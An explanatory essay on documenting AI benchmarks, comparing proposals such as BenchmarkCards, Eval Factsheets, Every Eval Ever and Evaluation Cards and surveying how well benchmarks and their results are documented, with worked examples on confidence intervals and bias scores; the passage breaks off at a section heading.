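# Holding AI Benchmarks to the Standards of Transparency, Fairness and Explainability Asked of AI Systems

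## What are AI systems asked to disclose, and what would the same demands mean for a benchmark?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. Public claims about what a model can do are often based on benchmark scores. Since about 2018, researchers, and later companies and governments, have come to expect the makers of AI systems to document how they built a system, provide evidence that it works fairly for different groups of people, and give some account of why it behaves as it does. Benchmark creators have faced much less pressure to do the same, although a bad test can make even a well-documented system look safer or more capable than it is.

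### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school mathematics problems, is among the simplest benchmarks. A typical item might read, "A baker fills four trays with twelve rolls each and sells thirty rolls. How many are left?" The harness is the software that gives the model the question, supplies any tools, sets limits and collects the reply. The grader then marks the reply, for GSM8K by a plain string match, so only 18 counts as correct. The score is the percentage of items the model gets right in one evaluation run, which is a single pass through the benchmark with particular settings.

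*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, divides GSM8K into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task that stands in for it (the word problems) and a metric (exact match). Testers still have to decide whether to provide a calculator. GSM8K's creators gave their own model one because arithmetic errors could distort a test of reasoning, but another laboratory might not. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend building the calculation into the benchmark itself.

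String matching takes little computation and is repeatable, but small differences in how an answer is worded can change the mark. Other graders include program tests, human markers and judge models, which are language models that mark the answers of other models. Judge models handle open-ended answers better, but their verdicts vary between runs and someone has to check them against human marking.

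The harness and the grader matter far more when the system under test is an agent, a model that works through many steps using tools. For example, in late 2025 Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that a researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. The same model scored 95% after those faults were fixed and it was run in a less restrictive harness.

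The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the project that produced the original score, lists Opus 4.5 at 77.78% on its results page for *Claude Code*, the harness behind the improvement. If that entry predates the corrected marking, as its distance from 95% suggests, the harness accounts for roughly 36 points of the 53-point jump and the marking for most of the rest. The project now declares the benchmark solved on its *CORE-Bench Hard* page.

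Harnesses do not always make this much difference. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long a task an agent can complete. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two specialised harnesses with METR's simpler default ones. Neither beat the default for the two models tested, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. So the effect depends on the test, and a reader who sees only a model's name and a percentage cannot guess how large the effect is.

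### What rests on a score

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four purposes of evaluation. Developers use evaluations to improve a model, buyers to choose between models, operators and regulators to judge whether a system is ready for use, and researchers to study what models can do. One benchmark is often used for all four purposes, even though these groups need different things from it. A developer wants fast, detailed diagnosis, while someone approving a deployment needs coverage of rare failures that could do serious damage.

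Benchmark scores are most visibly used in product launches. *More than Marketing?* (2024), which drew on interviews with practitioners, concluded that marketing materials may present benchmark scores as very meaningful, while most benchmarks offer limited help with deployment decisions. A buyer can see that a score of 80 is better than a score of 70, but can learn little else from the difference unless the benchmark was designed for the buyer's intended use.

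Buyers who write their own tests can go wrong too. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports, because Qodo's tests consisted of one-shot coding problems and missed the model's gains on longer work. Qodo then built a new set of tests. (Anthropic has an obvious interest in telling that story, but the mechanism is plausible enough.)

Governments also rely on scores for reasons separate from any legal duty to test. The AAIMES Network is an international group of government testing bodies. Its post *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, says regulators and policymakers need clear reporting to assess risks, compare systems and make decisions about oversight. But *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) warns that misusing a benchmark, or reading its results superficially, can lead people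 to believe a model is safe when it is not.

### Four proposals from 2018

The documents that people now expect with an AI system come largely from four proposals from a single year. The proposals were motivated in large part by a series of failures discovered only after systems were in use. They cite, for example, a study of three commercial gender classifiers that were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33% on darker-skinned women.

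*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that datasets come with a datasheet, as every electronic component does. A component's datasheet gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The questions for datasets fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. They are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. The paper opposes automating the process, which is partly meant to make dataset creators think about what they are doing while they can still change it.

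*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) calls for a description of whose language a dataset contains. A data statement gives the reasons for selecting the texts, the variety of language (English as spoken in Palo Alto, say, rather than just English), and the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social position of both the speakers and the annotators who labelled the data. The paper cites surveys of two conferences, which found that between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language they studied, and that it always appeared to be English.

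In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) moved from documenting data to documenting trained models. A model card is one or two pages long and has nine sections, including intended uses, out-of-scope uses, ethical considerations and results. The main innovation was to break the results down by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and gender, with confidence intervals where possible. Their sample card for a smile detector showed a problem that an average would have hidden, which was that the detector wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than it did other people.

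*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), from IBM Research, focuses on the finished service, which may combine several models. Its template was the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer vouches that a product meets a standard, usually based on its own tests. A FactSheet covers purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage (the history of the data and models), and includes direct questions about fairness and whether anyone can explain the service's outputs.

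All four proposals touch on testing, but none was designed to document a test. Sokol and colleagues define a benchmark as a dataset together with its metrics and the processing steps before and after the model answers. A datasheet or data statement can describe the dataset but has no section for the harness or the marking rule. Gebru and colleagues also state that a datasheet is not meant to demonstrate that a dataset measures what its creators intend. Model cards have a section on evaluation data, which covers the datasets used, the reasons for choosing them and the preprocessing. The smile-detector card lists the test portion of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The stated reason is that it was "chosen as a basic proof-of-concept".

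FactSheets come closest, with an item that reads "Describe the testing methodology." Arnold and colleagues filled one in for an imaginary fingerprint-verification service. The supplier names a public fingerprint collection as its test set, lists its metrics, and reports an equal error rate of 3.7% (the error rate at the setting where false matches and false rejections are equally common). When asked whether the test set has a datasheet, the supplier says it does not. The answer is honest, but it leaves the reader without a description of how the test set was built. The supplier can explain how it used the test set but can hardly account for somebody else's work in building it. Several groups have since designed disclosure formats specifically for benchmarks.

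### Transparency: how the test was made and run

For a benchmark, transparency means disclosing how the test was built and how each evaluation was run. The account of how it was built should cover where the items came from, who wrote the reference answers, when, and in which languages. The account of each run should include details such as the exact model version, the prompt, the harness and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the replies are). If a judge model did the marking, its version and instructions should be disclosed too. The AAIMES Network post adds the evaluator's relationship with the developer, because a company that tests its own model, known as first-party evaluation, has an interest in the result that readers ought to know about.

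Publishing a test can ruin it, whereas a company that publishes a description of its model may give something away to competitors, but the model works as well as before. Once a test is public, its items may end up in the training data of later models, which can then recall answers instead of working them out. This contamination can happen without any intent to cheat, since developers gather enormous quantities of training text from the public internet. When researchers wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, model scores dropped significantly, which Bean and colleagues read as a likely sign of contamination.

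The usual defence is to keep some items private, known as held-out items, and compare scores on the public and private portions. The AAIMES Network post asks evaluators to be as open as possible by default, but argues that only withholding a large proportion of a test set will reduce contamination substantially. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but together they mean that transparency about a test cannot require publishing everything. For the withheld items, evaluators have to publish a description of how the creators wrote and checked them instead.

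### Fairness: to whom?

When people ask whether an AI system is fair, they usually mean fair to those it affects. For a benchmark, there is also the separate question of whether it is fair to the companies whose models it ranks.

A test reflects the language of the people who wrote its items and the judgements of the people who decided which answers were right. Bender and Friedman point out that annotators' social position shapes how they perceive what they are labelling, and that the make-up of the test data limits what anyone can measure about a system. The supplier of the imaginary fingerprint service, for example, concedes that the system performs worse for people with a history of manual labour. Yet it ran its fairness check on its own employees and other office workers in the building, so the check missed this unfairness and found no systematic differences.

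This also means a model's fairness documentation can only be as good as the test it relies on. Mitchell and colleagues list skin type as a relevant factor, but the smile-detector card has no results by skin type because the public test data had no labels for it.

Fairness to developers requires testing their models under comparable conditions. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard was built partly because most models are never compared on the same benchmark in the same environment, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. But identical conditions do not guarantee equal treatment. Anthropic reports that METR found some of its own tasks told agents to reach a stated threshold, while the grader required them to exceed it. This penalised models that followed the instructions, even though the same rule applied to every model.

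A benchmark could be fair to developers but not to the people who use their models. For example, a test written entirely in American English might use the same harness and marking rule for every developer, yet provide very little information about how well their models serve speakers of other languages or other varieties of English.

### Explainability: why this score, and what does it mean?

An AI system is explainable if people can say why it produced a given output. Arnold and colleagues noted in 2018 that different users need different explanations and that nobody had a satisfactory way to measure how interpretable a model is. A benchmark looks easier to explain in one way, because people wrote its rules. An investigator with the records can trace a score back to individual replies and see why each one passed or failed, even if the model's workings remain obscure.

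Examining how a benchmark result was produced can change the verdict. In a customer-service benchmark, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that solved a flight-booking problem better for the customer than the test's designers had foreseen, but the grader recorded a failure. Anthropic says it does not take scores at face value until someone has looked into the details of the evaluation and read some of the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did.

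Even if we know why a model scored 83% on a benchmark, we may not know what that score measures. The ability or tendency that a benchmark is meant to measure is called its construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts a construct such as mathematical reasoning, which has to be inferred from performance on a set of problems, with a person's height, which can be measured directly with a tape measure. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the construct rather than something else, such as memory, familiarity with the answer format, or luck.

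One way to check what a benchmark measures is to compare it with other tests. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity), and the scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). Another way is to examine the problems themselves. Problems from a contest that bans calculators tend to have numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score on them would not show that a model can handle large numbers. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They are more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning", the sort of inference that headline writers make without noticing.

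A score also has a margin of error. The Canadian institute's post for the AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. A user wants to know how the model would do on similar questions in general, and another hundred questions would have given a somewhat different score. The 95% confidence interval for this score is 74% to 89%, a range calculated by a method that captures the underlying success rate about 95 times in 100.

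The standard error of a proportion p measured on n questions is √(p(1−p)/n), which is about 0.038 for a score of 0.83 on 100 questions. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 7.4 percentage points either way, or a range of roughly 76% to 90%. The institute's figures match the Wilson interval, a common refinement that shifts the range slightly towards 50% and is more reliable when scores are very high or very low. Halving the margin takes about four times as many questions.

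Suppose a rival model scores 87 on the same hundred questions. The same formula gives an interval of 79% to 92%, which overlaps heavily with the first, so the four-point lead is weak evidence that the rival is better. The two percentages alone can't establish which model is better, but an analyst with both sets of answers might detect a smaller difference by comparing them question by question.

The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were selected, and it assumes that those questions are a fair sample of the wider set. It does not account for contamination or a faulty grader, so an interval around the original 42% on CORE-Bench would not have revealed the marking errors. Even this information is usually missing. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

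## What would a datasheet or model card for a benchmark contain?

To interpret a benchmark score, a reader needs a description of the benchmark, a record of the evaluation run and an overview of the model's results on other benchmarks. These belong in separate documents because they change at different rates. A benchmark may stay the same for years, while every run has its own settings and every new model has its own results.

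Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) reports that the scores came from different harnesses, the software used to run the benchmark. Even a perfect description of MMLU would not have explained the gap, because the difference was in how the benchmark was run.

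Researchers have proposed formats for all of these documents. Sokol and colleagues' BenchmarkCards and Bordes and colleagues' Eval Factsheets describe a benchmark. Every Eval Ever is a format for recording a single run. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a summary of one model's results across benchmarks. A different proposal with a confusingly similar name, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), joins the records of benchmarks, runs and models. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) adds a protocol for writing down decisions before a run begins. (There are narrower formats too, such as STREAM for chemical and biological evaluations.)

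### The fields of a BenchmarkCard

Sokol and colleagues demonstrate their template on BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. A typical item might mention a teenager and a pensioner in a phone shop and ask which of them needed help with the settings. The model can name either person or answer that it cannot tell. In the ambiguous version, "cannot tell" is correct. The disambiguated version adds a sentence that shows who needed help.

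The template has 30 fields in six sections. *Benchmark details* covers the name, a short overview, the type of data, the subject areas, the languages, links to the paper and code, and similar benchmarks. The last field matters because tests with similar labels can measure different things. A social media company worried about offensive output would learn more from RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how readily a model continues a text with toxic language, than from BBQ.

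*Purpose and intended users* has fields for the goal, audience, tasks, limitations and out-of-scope uses. *Data* covers the source, size, format and annotation of the items. It is the part most like a datasheet, though much shorter than the questionnaire Gebru and colleagues proposed.

*Methodology* goes furthest beyond the older documents. It has separate fields for the evaluation method, the metrics, the formula, the meaning of high and low scores, the results of reference models, and the creators' quality checks. *Targeted risks* links the benchmark to IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a structured list of AI risks, and describes the harm that could follow if a model did badly. A card for an arithmetic test can omit this section. *Ethical and legal considerations* covers privacy, consent, licensing and compliance with regulations.

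The template oddly has no field for a version number or a release date. Benchmarks change when people fix faulty items, and one user whom Sokol and colleagues interviewed named recency as something to check before choosing a test. It is also unclear who should keep the cards up to date. Anyone can contribute to the project's public repository, but Sokol and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee people will.

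### What the two user studies can show

Sokol and colleagues tried the template with benchmark users and benchmark authors. They had the language model gpt-4o-mini draft 100 cards from published papers. Then they interviewed ten users for 30 to 45 minutes each and gave each an example card to review. The users were six PhD students, two postdoctoral researchers, a designer and a technical-sales engineer.

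The users liked the brevity and consistent structure. One, who did not trust non-chemists to label chemistry data, went straight to the validation field to see how the items had been labelled. More than half independently suggested adding example items, which the 30-field template did not include, and explicit comparisons with similar benchmarks.

Ten interviews are enough to find a common problem. If 30% of all users would notice a particular gap in the card, the chance that at least one of ten randomly chosen users would notice it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But the interviews cannot show that cards lead to better choices, because nobody had to choose a benchmark with a card and then without one. They are evidence of what people expected to find useful. None of the ten was a regulator or auditor, although Sokol and colleagues hope that both will use the cards.

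In the other study, benchmark authors checked the draft cards for their own work. Of 25 responses, 10 described the card as correct or in need of only minor clarification. Sokol and colleagues conclude that authors "largely confirmed" the cards' accuracy, which seems generous. Even if the 25 were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of cards that pass would run from about 23% to 59%, and authors chose whether to reply. The errors they reported included wrong dataset sizes and repository links, and risks that did not seem to apply. These are mostly faults in the drafting rather than in the template, whose structure most authors praised.

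### More detail on the grader

Bordes and colleagues' Eval Factsheets cover much of the same information in 27 questions, some mandatory and some optional, but with more detail on marking and reliability. The questions come under five headings: context (who made the test and when), scope (what it measures), structure (where the items come from), method (how a run works and who or what marks the answers) and alignment, which here means whether the test reliably measures what its creators claim.

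If a judge model marks the answers, Bordes and colleagues want the factsheet to include its name, its instructions, its temperature and its agreement with other judges or with people. If the benchmark has held-out items, they want the factsheet to state what fraction the creators withhold, how they restrict access and how often they replace the items.

Their factsheet for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversation questions with GPT-4 as the judge, states that GPT-4's verdicts match human preferences about 80% of the time and that a second judge, Claude 2, agrees with GPT-4 75% of the time. It also states that testers swap the order of the two answers, because a judge model may favour whichever comes first. A BenchmarkCard has only a general validation field for these details.

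However, the same factsheet mistakenly describes MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, as a continuous arena with periodic updates. That description fits Chatbot Arena, a separate project that the factsheet lists as a similar benchmark. The factsheet for HumanEval, a programming test, leaves the size field blank, although it gives the number of problems (164) further down under limitations. If the designers of a form make such mistakes in their three showcase examples, other people will make them too, so somebody has to check completed forms.

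Bordes and colleagues intend their factsheet to supplement datasheets and model cards, which would still describe the data and the model. One factsheet could serve every model card that reports a score on a given test, so each developer would not have to describe the test again.

### A short card for BBQ

A short card for BBQ might look like this. Most of the facts come from Sokol and colleagues' card, and the last column gives the older document that had a similar field.

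| Field | Entry for BBQ | Origin of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure how far a model's answers reflect social biases | Datasheet |
| Source of items | Hand-written templates about social biases | Datasheet |
| Size | 58,492 examples | Datasheet |
| Checks on items | Validation by crowdworkers | Datasheet |
| Licence and privacy | CC-BY-4.0; synthetic data with no personal information | Datasheet |
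| Language | US English; extensions exist in Korean, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish | Data statement |
| Intended users | Researchers, developers and AI ethics specialists | Model card |
| Metrics | Accuracy, plus separate bias scores for ambiguous and disambiguated items | Model card |
| Results by group | Separate scores for age, race, religion, disability and other categories | Model card |
| Grader version | Release number, and the rule for matching a free-text reply to one of the three answers (missing from the published card) | New |
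| Score interpretation | 0 is neutral; 100 means the answers always fit the stereotype; −100 means they always go against it | New |
| Out-of-scope claims | "This model is unbiased"; "this model will treat job applicants fairly"; any claim about untested languages | New |

The grader version matters because correcting a grader can raise a score without any change in the model, as happened with CORE-Bench. On BBQ, a grader that looks for an exact phrase could reject a correct reply such as "Nothing here suggests it was one or the other." Without a version number, readers could compare scores from before and after a fix without knowing that the grader had changed.

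Score interpretation is easy to get wrong. Sokol and colleagues' card lists two bias scores for BBQ but gives only one formula, the percentage of answers other than "unknown" that match the stereotype. By that formula, a model that picked people at random would score 50%. The BBQ paper rescales the figure so that zero is neutral, by doubling the proportion and subtracting one. For ambiguous items, it also multiplies the result by the share of wrong answers.

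Suppose a model answers 1,000 ambiguous items. It correctly answers "cannot tell" 800 times and picks a person 200 times, and 150 of those 200 answers fit the stereotype. The formula on the card gives 75%. The creators' formula gives (2 × 0.75 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.10, or 10%. Both numbers describe the same answers, but a buyer who found 75% in one report and 10% in another could easily conclude that one model was far more biased than the other.

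Model cards have a section on out-of-scope uses, and BenchmarkCards kept it. But the entry for BBQ is "Deploying models without addressing biases", which is advice about models, whereas a reader of a benchmark card needs to know which conclusions the score cannot support. For example, a low bias score on BBQ's multiple-choice questions is weak evidence about how a model would rank job applicants, even if BBQ does measure bias, which is open to dispute.

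### Recording the run

A benchmark card cannot contain the settings of runs that have not happened yet. Batzner and colleagues therefore designed Every Eval Ever as a file that software can read, with one file per run. It has five blocks:

- The source block records who ran the test, their relationship with the developer, and whether the contributor ran it or copied the result from a paper or leaderboard.
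- The model block identifies the model and the service or software that ran it, since the same model can give different answers through different providers.
- The configuration block contains settings such as the temperature and the number of samples.
- The results block contains the score, its possible range and whether higher is better. (A score of 0.31 would be good on some toxicity tests and poor on a coding test.)
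- An optional block links to the individual questions and replies.

Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, shows why the record needs an exact definition of the metric. A program calculates it by dividing the model's total prediction error by the number of units in the text and taking the exponential of the result. Some programs count words and others count tokens, the fragments of text that models process. For the same total error on the same text, the model Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Lower perplexity is better, so a careless reader might mistake this for a big difference in quality.

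Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because a strict standard would have excluded many existing results. If nobody knows the temperature, the field stays empty instead of taking a default value. The collection keeps conflicting results, including the two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B. Converters translate the logs of three widely used harnesses (HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI), so testers don't have to retype anything. By May 2026, the collection had more than 200,000 results on 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

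A shared format cannot supply details that nobody recorded, though. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records include the temperature.

The optional block may be the most valuable. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the results with the official ones item by item. On one reasoning test, the official replies from Pythia, an open model, were empty and all scored zero, while the new replies were not empty and scored slightly higher. On another test, the two runs used different examples despite following the same recipe. An average score would have hidden both problems. Batzner and colleagues note that even item-level records do not always reveal the cause of a mismatch.

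### Decisions made before the run

A team could run BBQ with five differently worded prompts, publish the run with the lowest bias score and fill in every field of every form truthfully. The published result would still be misleading. Carro and colleagues make this complaint about Eval Factsheets, which they think can "wash" questionable practices after the fact and give a false sense of quality.

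PREP-Eval is based on a practice from medicine and psychology, where researchers often register a study's methods before collecting data. It has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the planning phase, the team files its plan in a repository that records the date. At the end of the evaluation, it files a report explaining every departure from the plan, so readers can see what changed. For BBQ, the team would specify the prompt, the grader and the bias score in advance, and would have to explain a switch to another prompt. The registration can also be private, which would suit tests with sensitive content.

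There is little evidence so far that this works for AI evaluation. Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to six cases, but five are existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical, so they don't show how well it would work for a team that followed it from the start.

A date stamp also shows only when somebody filed a plan. A developer could run the test privately, find the most flattering settings and then register them. Carro and colleagues recommend public registration partly because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan, and the results of the secret run would then no longer match it. This seems likely to discourage cheating mainly where an outside reviewer can insist on changes.

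### One model's results across benchmarks

Dhar and colleagues' EvalCards are for readers who are more interested in a model than in any single test. The proposal grew out of a review of 68 papers on how people report evaluations. Each card lists the types of input and output tested, the languages tested, and the scores, with the benchmark, metric and prompting method for each. Further sections are for safety tests, risk assessments by outsiders and the developer's footnotes.

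Dhar and colleagues filled in cards for three models from public documents and found gaps in all three. When Alibaba announced Qwen3-4B-Base, it mentioned training on 119 languages without making clear which of them anyone had tested. They had to work through the cited benchmarks to compile a list of 63, and they found no safety results for the model. For OLMo 2, an open model, they found a single safety score averaged over six datasets, so a reader could not tell whether the model did badly on, say, toxicity and well on everything else. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they could not establish which metric was used for any of the 13 scores.

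The layout clearly needs a column for scores whose prompting method is unknown. It has one column for scores from zero-shot prompting (where the model sees no worked examples) and one for alternative prompting. When Dhar and colleagues could not tell which method a developer had used, they put the score under "alternative". All of Gemini's scores are there, so a reader might conclude that Google used some special method.

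Dhar and colleagues describe the format as preliminary and acknowledge that they have yet to test it with users.

### Joining the records

Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards are meant to spare readers from piecing all this together. According to *What Evaluation Cards is built on*, a help page from EvalEval, the group behind the project, the system combines run records from Every Eval Ever with benchmark descriptions from Auto-BenchmarkCards, which are BenchmarkCards written by a language model. It adds details such as release dates from public model catalogues, and runs no evaluations of its own.

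Each score gets a path with up to five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. A family is a group of related benchmarks, and a composite is a named collection that someone reports together. A split is a part of one benchmark, such as the algebra questions. If someone claims that GPT-5 did well "on MATH", the path might list the MATH family, the composite published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the MATH-500 benchmark, its advanced-mathematics split and accuracy. The reader can then see that the claim is about one part of one version of the test.

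The paths depend on software that recognises when different names refer to the same model or benchmark. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 examples of each by hand and found that the software was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. An error could attach a score to the wrong description or make two different benchmarks look like one.

The system then calculates four signals.

| Signal | What a reader wants to know | Required fields |
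|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else rerun this test? | Temperature and maximum reply length; for agents, also the harness, evaluation plan and limits |
| Completeness | How much documentation does this benchmark have? | 28 fields covering the benchmark and its results |
| Provenance | Who reported the score, and has anyone else reported one? | The evaluator's relationship with the developer, plus risk labels from the benchmark's card |
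| Comparability | Do different set-ups and testers get similar scores? | At least two scores, with their settings and the evaluators' relationships with the developer |

The reproducibility signal is a warning that appears if any required field is empty. For an ordinary question-and-answer test, the required fields do not include the exact prompt or the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), so a result can avoid the warning and still be impossible to repeat. Even so, 96.5% of the results in the collection trigger it.

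Completeness is an average over the 28 fields, with partial credit for fields that have several parts. A benchmark with 20 filled fields, one half-filled field and seven empty ones would score 20.5/28, or 73%. Every field has the same weight, so the licence counts as much as the explanation of what the benchmark's score means.

A low score may also reflect gaps in the system's own coverage. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, the 64 with a matching Auto-BenchmarkCard score 93% on completeness and the others score 11%. Some of the others may have excellent documentation that nobody has turned into a card. Reuel and colleagues worry more about high scores, which developers could present as proof of a good test even though a high score shows only that someone filled in the fields. The system therefore gives no grades or pass marks.

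The comparability signal flags reported scores that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range. It flags GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, which run from 84.7% to 98.9% depending on who reported them. But the threshold doesn't account for the size of the test. A net change of six answers triggers the flag on a test with 100 questions, while BBQ would need a change of nearly 3,000. Ordinary randomness in a model's replies could cause the six-answer change.

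Readers can view the same records in two modes. The default summary mode puts everything in plain language, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The research mode lists the missing fields and shows which settings differed between conflicting scores. Reuel and colleagues drew on interviews with 12 people, including technical evaluators, engineers and policy staff, to design the modes. The policy staff wanted clear conclusions because they had little time for technical detail. Most feedback was positive, but the interviewees came from the researchers' own networks, and a systematic usability study is still to come.

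### Filling in the cards by hand or by machine

Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because filling one in was supposed to make creators think. *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people often don't fill them in. It cites a study that found only 14% of model cards mentioned risks, and that 96% of those mentions were identical. Few of the people who wrote those mentions can have been thinking about the risks of their own model.

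Hofmann and colleagues' system first collects a benchmark's catalogue entry, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and its research paper. A language model then writes the card, and another program adds likely risks. To check the card, a language model breaks it into short factual statements, and the system searches the collected documents for evidence on each one. A tool called FactReasoner then scores each statement from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means that the documents support the statement, near 0 that they contradict it, and around 0.5 that they are inconclusive. Statements with low scores go back to the language model or to a person for correction.

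This process can catch invented facts, but it cannot reliably catch omissions. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a benchmark mainly in English and Spanish with a few questions that address Portuguese. A card that listed only Portuguese would pass the check, because the documents mention Portuguese. The check also relies on the same documents the model used to write the card, so it will miss any error in the original paper. Hofmann and colleagues report no error rate for finished cards. The closest evidence is a survey of benchmark authors by Sokol and colleagues, who used a simpler drafting method without this check.

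Machine drafting is still the only realistic way to cover the hundreds of older benchmarks whose creators have moved on. It suits fields such as size, licence and format, where the answer is already in a document and a person can check it in seconds. It is a poor fit for the fields that are new to benchmark cards, because the creators may know things they never put in the paper, such as that the grader mishandles certain replies or that a popular reading of the scores is wrong. A language model cannot recover that information, and if it fills the field with something plausible, readers will no longer see that the information is missing.

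## How well are benchmarks and their results documented today?

A benchmark without a card may still be well documented, because the same information can be in its paper, its code repository or reports from people who have run it. Since 2024, researchers have carried out four surveys of how much of this information is available. Each survey counted something different, so the percentages are easy to misread. For example, a median completeness of 10.7% in one survey reflects how the researchers gathered their data more than how well the benchmarks are documented.

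### Popular benchmarks in 2024

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria. Sixteen were for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, and eight were for other kinds of AI. The criteria came from earlier literature and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and model users. They cover design (have the creators defined the ability they are testing?), implementation (can other people run the code?), documentation (is there a discussion of limitations?) and maintenance (can users report a problem?).

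A benchmark earned 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 if its creators mentioned the issue without dealing with it, and 0 otherwise. At least two of the researchers scored each benchmark separately and then agreed on a final score. They consider an average of 10 reasonably good.

Scores averaged 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation and 9.6 for maintenance, but only 6.2 for implementation. Creators were much better at describing their tests than at helping other people run them. The average score for providing a script that reproduces the published results was just 3.75, but benchmarks differed sharply. Seventeen had no easy-to-run script, four had one that covered some of the results, and only three had one that covered them all.

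Reporting of statistical significance averaged 5.62. For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the creators neither ran the same model more than once nor reported any uncertainty. A two-point lead means little if a model's score changes by three points when the test is repeated.

MMLU, a collection of exam questions, had the lowest overall score, at 5.5. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0. Reuel and colleagues point out that the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality, and that the UK AI Safety Institute included both in its testing software.

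All 46 criteria have equal weight in these quality scores, so comments in the code count as much as a definition of the ability being tested. The researchers also left out construct validity because they thought assessing it would need experts in each subject. MMLU's score of 5.5 therefore shows that it came with poor supporting material, not that its questions are half as good as GPQA's.

These results are now dated. Creators can submit new benchmarks or request a reassessment through the BetterBench website, but its front page still lists 24 assessed benchmarks. The page also misstates one of the paper's statistical findings, although BetterBench itself assesses benchmarks on their statistics. It reports "statistically significant quality differences within and across both categories" of benchmark, but the paper found no statistically significant difference between the two categories' average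 scores.

### Definitions and error bars

The review by Bean and colleagues is much larger and focuses on what benchmark papers claim to measure. The researchers started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model removed most of the irrelevant ones, and 29 experts read the rest, leaving 445 papers.

Of those papers, 78.2% define the ability or tendency that the benchmark is supposed to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the papers give a definition that most specialists would accept (0.782 × 0.522). A contested definition isn't necessarily a fault, because some concepts, such as "harmlessness", have no agreed definition, and the creator of a benchmark can only state one and use it consistently. The 22% of papers with no definition are a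 bigger problem, because their readers have to guess what the score measures.

Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offer some evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to, though the standard of evidence was fairly low. For example, using real programming tasks to test programming counted. Fewer compare their benchmark with others on the same subject (35.2%) or give a human score (32.4%).

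Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of benchmarks use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. In BetterBench, Reuel and colleagues found repeated runs or some measure of uncertainty in 10 of 24 benchmarks, or 42%. The two figures are compatible because Reuel and colleagues gave credit for repeated runs and chose benchmarks that were already popular, while Bean and colleagues included hundreds of little-known ones.

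Two reviewers read each paper in a random sample of 46, and their average agreement was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, random answers would agree half the time, so a kappa of 0.524 corresponds to agreement on about 76% of papers (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.524). That is high enough to establish that definitions are common and statistical tests are rare, but too low to put much weight on the difference between 35.2% and 32.4%.

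Bean and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Some of those appear in product launches, so the survey may miss tests that matter a lot to buyers.

### What the papers leave out about a run

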